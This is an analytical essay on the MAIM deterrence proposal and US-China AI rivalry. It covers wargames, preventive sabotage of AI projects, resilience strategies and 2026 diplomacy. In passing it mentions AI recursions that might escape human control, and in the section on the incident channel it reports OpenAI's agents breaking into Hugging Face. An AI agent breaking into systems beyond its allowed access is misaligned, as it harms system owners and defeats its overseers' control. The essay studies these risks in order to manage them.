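RAND's "Cyber Surprise" is the exercise that comes closest to simulating use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from Faster, Please!, describes six sessions in 2025. The players, who included outside experts and some former senior officials, acted as the cabinet members who advise the president in an emergency. In the scenario, China switches on an AI system that quickly repairs software flaws, and the United States begins to lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing is responsible.

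Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, and several made "use-it-or-lose-it" arguments. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. They argued for these actions despite knowing little about what the system could do, how American models compared with it, or who was behind the attacks. This supports the prediction that governments will most fear losing secret access, and that uncertainty about the facts will not always stop them from acting.

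The scenario does tilt the players toward action, since the access is disappearing and the country is already under attack. The players also advised a president about a China whose moves RAND had written beforehand, so the exercise shows what frightened advisers might propose but not how a real Chinese government would respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that in a related game, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

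In the two-sided games that Abecassis describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both kept making progress, but more slowly, and he calls the result stable. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he concedes that the sample is small. The pattern resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's model. It suggests that MAIM may not stop a bid for superintelligence, and gives some reassurance that the first act of sabotage would not lead straight to war.

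Other moves may be more dangerous than sabotage. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game *Intelligence Rising* in which the American team cut off all chip exports to China. Within an hour, this trade measure had brought the simulated world closer to war, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. Because the moderator made that judgment, it is evidence of what the game's designers considered plausible.

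*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND built to study preventive action. RAND uses it to examine when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the competition. RAND calls its findings so far "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. Running the game repeatedly with the same forces but different beliefs about AGI could test whether belief in a sudden decisive lead makes players attack, which single sessions with a fixed scenario cannot do.

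## Whether the instability comes from the threats or from the race

RAND could also use Breakwater to compare players whose governments have declared a policy of sabotaging dangerous AI projects with players whose governments have no such policy. If both groups attacked equally often, that would support the main defense of MAIM, which is Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and that rival states would face them under any policy.

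### What governments would do without a policy

Rehman and colleagues expected governments to attack too early because of poor intelligence, and Arnold feared that hidden progress or a sudden breakthrough would catch governments off guard. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but say they come from developing advanced AI in general. They claim that if states are rational and take no steps to cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable." In their view, governments would drift into "unstructured preemption" without MAIM, and MAIM would give them rules for preemption.

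"Unavoidable" is too strong. Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance that China would delay American AI by six months or more if the United States were ahead, though lesser sabotage is more likely. Mazarr doubts that either government is thinking in these terms yet. American officials and AI leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that openly released models will win China influence abroad in the long run. Announcing a sabotage policy to governments that think this way might start the contest it is meant to regulate.

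Suppose that MAIM's rules would halve the chance that a crisis over AI ends in war, from 20% to 10%. If a crisis is 90% likely without a declared policy and certain with one, the policy cuts the overall risk of war from 18% to 10%. If a crisis is 30% likely without the policy and 80% likely with it, the policy raises the risk from 6% to 8%. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is therefore strongest if governments already fear an intelligence recursion, and weakest if most officials have not thought much about one.

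### What declaring a policy would add

Declaring a policy of sabotage would greatly change some of the pressures on a state to attack early but would hardly affect others.

| Pressure | Without a declared policy | What a declaration adds | What MAIM's measures could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead | Already present | Little | Inspections could show that the rival is not racing |
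| Mistaken alarms | Already present | Agencies have a duty to look for triggers, so they raise more alarms | Inspections could catch many mistakes |
| Fear that the chance to strike will pass | Already present | Targets have more reason to hide | Agreements could limit hardening |
| Fear of being sabotaged | Present but weaker | A great deal | Clear red lines could reassure harmless projects |
| Ease of justifying an attack | Low | A great deal, because MAIM's authors want such attacks to become more acceptable | Ties to concrete security interests could limit abuse |

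Governments already expect some sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI research, and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centers, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. But preparing an attack is less alarming than promising to carry one out. Suppose a state would lose 60 if its AI project were sabotaged and 15 if it moved the project somewhere safer. If the state sees a 10% chance of sabotage, it expects to lose 6 and leaves the project where it is. If a rival's announcement raises that chance to 40%, the expected loss is 24 and the state moves the project. The state may have had no interest in dominance, but its rival now sees it hiding its project.

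Hendrycks and Khoja count this expense as a benefit because a state that spends heavily on protection has less to spend on research. That helps when the state is racing, but a harmless project would face the same expense.

Declaring a policy would also affect how acceptable sabotage seems. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model is normal today, while firing missiles at a data center is unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja want this to change, and expect it to as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But the norm that developed around nuclear weapons was against using them, whereas MAIM depends on people becoming more willing to accept attacks, at least of a certain kind.

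Whether this would make early strikes more likely depends on which attacks people come to accept. In the strike-or-wait model, a government whose suspicion is right suffers the same losses from striking now or later, provided a late strike is still worthwhile. Among the losses from striking, only those from hitting a harmless rival therefore affect the threshold. If other states forgave attacks on real recursions but still condemned mistakes, the thresholds would stay at 29% when the window is closing fast and 67% when it is mostly open. If they punished mistakes twice as severely, the thresholds would rise to 44% and 80%. Such a norm could make governments more careful than they are now, but only if other states found out about the mistakes, and covert sabotage would often keep them hidden.

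If rivals know that a limited attack is not the start of a war, each attack is less dangerous. The drawback of the escalation ladder is that a state also loses less by attacking, whether or not its suspicion is right. If the ladder halved the attacker's loss from a strike from 20 to 10, the thresholds would fall from 29% to 17% and from 67% to 50%. Nuclear strategists call a similar problem the stability-instability paradox, in which two states that feel safe from all-out war become more willing to fight small wars.

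A narrow red line helps with another of the critics' objections. Rehman and colleagues argued that halting AI development leaves a state essentially as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses its program either way, so the threat gives it no reason to stop. That is a good objection to a threat against all advanced AI. But if the threat covers only a recursion, a state that holds back keeps its data centers and customers, which it may lose if it goes ahead.

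### Whether sabotage is self-defense

Rehman and colleagues also objected on principle, calling the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is acting coercively, while a rival that threatens to stop it is preserving some balance of power. They consider such a threat proportionate because a state with complete power could escape the nuclear retaliation that now deters mass killing.

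The critics are right that a threat to wreck something unless its owner stops is coercive. They are also right that each state would decide for itself when to act, because MAIM in its minimal form requires no treaty. The dispute is over whether the danger justifies this. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not, and most of the sabotage MAIM covers is preventive. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favor.

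Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is strongest when a recursion might escape human control, because the danger would then not depend on the developer's intentions. Sabotage is harder to defend as a response to a "bid for complete power", because identifying such a bid requires a judgment about intentions. A company might begin a recursion to build better products, and its government might have no plan to dominate anyone.

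The principle would justify Chinese sabotage of an American recursion as readily as American sabotage of a Chinese one, so an American president who accepted it for American operations would have to expect Beijing to invoke it too. Stability depends less on whether the sabotage is justified than on whether the victim thinks it is, since a government that thinks its laboratory did nothing wrong will probably respond as it would to any other attack.

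### Mutual restraint and riding out AGI

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI in China and elsewhere, including signs of misuse or loss of control, and gets better at tracing attacks.
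- It keeps investing so that it never falls decisively behind.
- It makes its society and AI industry resilient, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, duplicate facilities and training for emergencies.

Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove the suspicion between the two countries. He sees the promises as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

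He also thinks the path to superintelligence will probably bring a series of separate threats, such as a lethal pathogen, an attack on the power grid or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Few of them would come from a great power, and bombing a rival's data centers would not help against them. Resilience would help whether or not MAIM's account of the race is correct. In a related argument, RAND suggested in July 2026 that if damaging AI incidents become common, a country that manages them well could outperform the country that wins the race to build the most advanced AI.

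Frelinger and Mueller agree with Hendrycks and Khoja that the race itself is dangerous. They attribute the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals build with AI. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep later options open.

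These proposals make most sense if a state can safely come second. Fearon gives the best argument that it can. In his view, AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear power, which could respond to any serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. Governments would then have less reason to take extreme measures to prevent a rival from getting AGI first. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes that the American government has little influence on those beliefs compared with companies that want to attract investors.

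Mazarr's plan would leave some of the instability in place. If both countries invest to avoid falling behind, they keep racing. Even when they are nearly equal, one could gain a sudden lead by beginning a recursion first. Mazarr discounts this possibility because he expects gradual progress.

### Exposed projects or protected ones

MAIM's proponents want AI projects to stay what Hendrycks and Khoja call "visible and vulnerable", while proponents of resilience want them to be hard to cripple. MAIM's proponents also want data centers built far from cities, but Mueller notes that a state can make its threat of retaliation more believable by putting possible targets near civilians, since a strike would then be more likely to escalate.

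Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability as one way to reassure a rival, but doubts that the United States could achieve it, since the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and belongs mostly to private companies. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize how vulnerable frontier projects are because of their huge data centers, lax security and fragile chip supply. Both views may be right, because a state might be able to disrupt the leading projects but not cripple the whole industry.

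Exposure lowers the incentive to strike early if a government can be confident that it will notice a recursion in time and that sabotage will still work then. It can then wait, even if it is certain that a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe for it, though it still intends to attack if the rival goes ahead.

Resilience can remove the reason to attack, either by making a strike less likely to succeed or by reducing the loss from a rival's victory. In the strike-or-wait model, no strike is worthwhile if it has only a 15% chance of success, or if the loss from the rival's victory falls from 100 to 25. But different states control these quantities. The United States can make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed by protecting its laboratories, and can reduce what it has to fear from Chinese AI by protecting its hospitals and power grid. Neither makes China less afraid of American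 AI. Only China can do most of what would reduce that fear, for instance by making sure that its nuclear forces would survive. American defenses against Chinese missiles would make that harder. If Frelinger and Mueller's advice on countering rivals' military capabilities led to such defenses, the strategy could frighten China more than it reassured it.

This suggests that it would be safer for each side to secure its nuclear forces and essential services before either protects its AI projects much further. Suppose that sabotage would be 80% likely to work today, but the United States announces a program that will cut the chance to 15%. If China expects a loss of 100 from an American victory, it has reason to strike once it is 25% sure that the United States is racing. Without the program, and with good intelligence, it would have had no reason to hurry. If China had first reduced its expected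 loss to 25, the program would give it no reason to strike at all.

Much of this is compatible with MAIM, because its warning against hardening concerns AI projects. Mueller says that many resilience measures threaten nobody, and he considers the ability to trace attacks desirable under any strategy. The two countries could therefore make their societies harder to hurt and their attackers easier to identify while leaving their largest data centers open to inspection. Even so, Fearon allows that AGI could lead to advances in missile defense and targeting that set off a new nuclear arms race, which would keep each side's fears high whatever it did to protect itself.

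Moving from resilience back to exposure might be harder. Once a state has hidden and duplicated its projects, it cannot easily prove that it has revealed them all. Iraq had this problem before the 2003 invasion, when it could not convince Washington that it had no banned weapons. A government unsure which approach is right therefore has some reason to leave its projects visible for now, especially as building underground is slow and expensive.

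### Retaliation and concealment

Wildeford and Delaney sketch a more confrontational alternative, in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for rivals to tell how far those projects had advanced or where to strike. They call this risky but say it keeps open "the option of decisive US victory" and is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

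The threat could work well against missile strikes. Suppose the attacker would lose 300 from massive retaliation and thinks the United States is 20% likely to carry it out. This adds an expected loss of 60 to the usual loss of 20 from striking. With a total expected loss of 80, a government gains nothing by striking, even if its rival is certain to be racing. The threat would do much less against quiet interference, because the victim often could not tell whom to punish.

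This strategy would also do nothing about the motive for sabotage, and might strengthen it. Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic. That goal could hardly reassure Chinese leaders, since it is close to what MAIM's proponents expect them to fear. Concealment would also leave them guessing about American progress. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case in which strategic desperation led to disaster, and thinks China's leaders could feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

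Domestic politics could push the United States toward a settlement or away from one. Wildeford and Delaney think that if a president negotiated under the threat of sabotage, opponents might portray it as giving in to blackmail. Opposition to war might equally push a president into a settlement that the country would be better off refusing.

### What governments had done by late 2026

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China took a small step toward reassurance by announcing regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI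 in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks concern superintelligence in MAIM's sense. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

The governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both governments would first need to make their AI companies report such events, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that if an incident affected nuclear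 command systems, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

A threshold for reporting an accident should be easier to agree on than a red line for sabotage, because a government that gets it wrong either sends an unnecessary warning or fails to send a needed one. The channel could help with one danger critics raise, that a state mistakes another country's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But China would not learn from an accident warning whether an American laboratory had begun a recursion. Either government could ask through the channel but would have no way to check the answer.

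In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help them agree on which capabilities are dangerous. He also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

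Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

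These steps resemble Mazarr's approach more than MAIM, since they combine talks with continued competition. They stop well short of a promise by the two countries not to attack each other's AI projects. They also lack the limits on dangerous research, and the inspections to enforce them, that Hendrycks and Khoja consider essential. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He also says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. This belief makes talks on cooperation harder, but it also gives Beijing less reason to consider sabotage. Tighter chip controls could weaken it.

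Some American politicians want to end the race rather than manage it. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence and urging researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An American ban would reduce China's fear of American AI if China believed it, but Americans would still fear Chinese AI unless China also adopted a ban.

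The September announcement and the statements from Shenzhen contain no threat to sabotage any AI project. Either government could still have secretly prepared such sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja would expect its agencies to do so routinely. A secret policy would carry many of the risks that critics attribute to MAIM, including mistaken attacks and retaliation, but it would do little to deter a rival that did not know about it.
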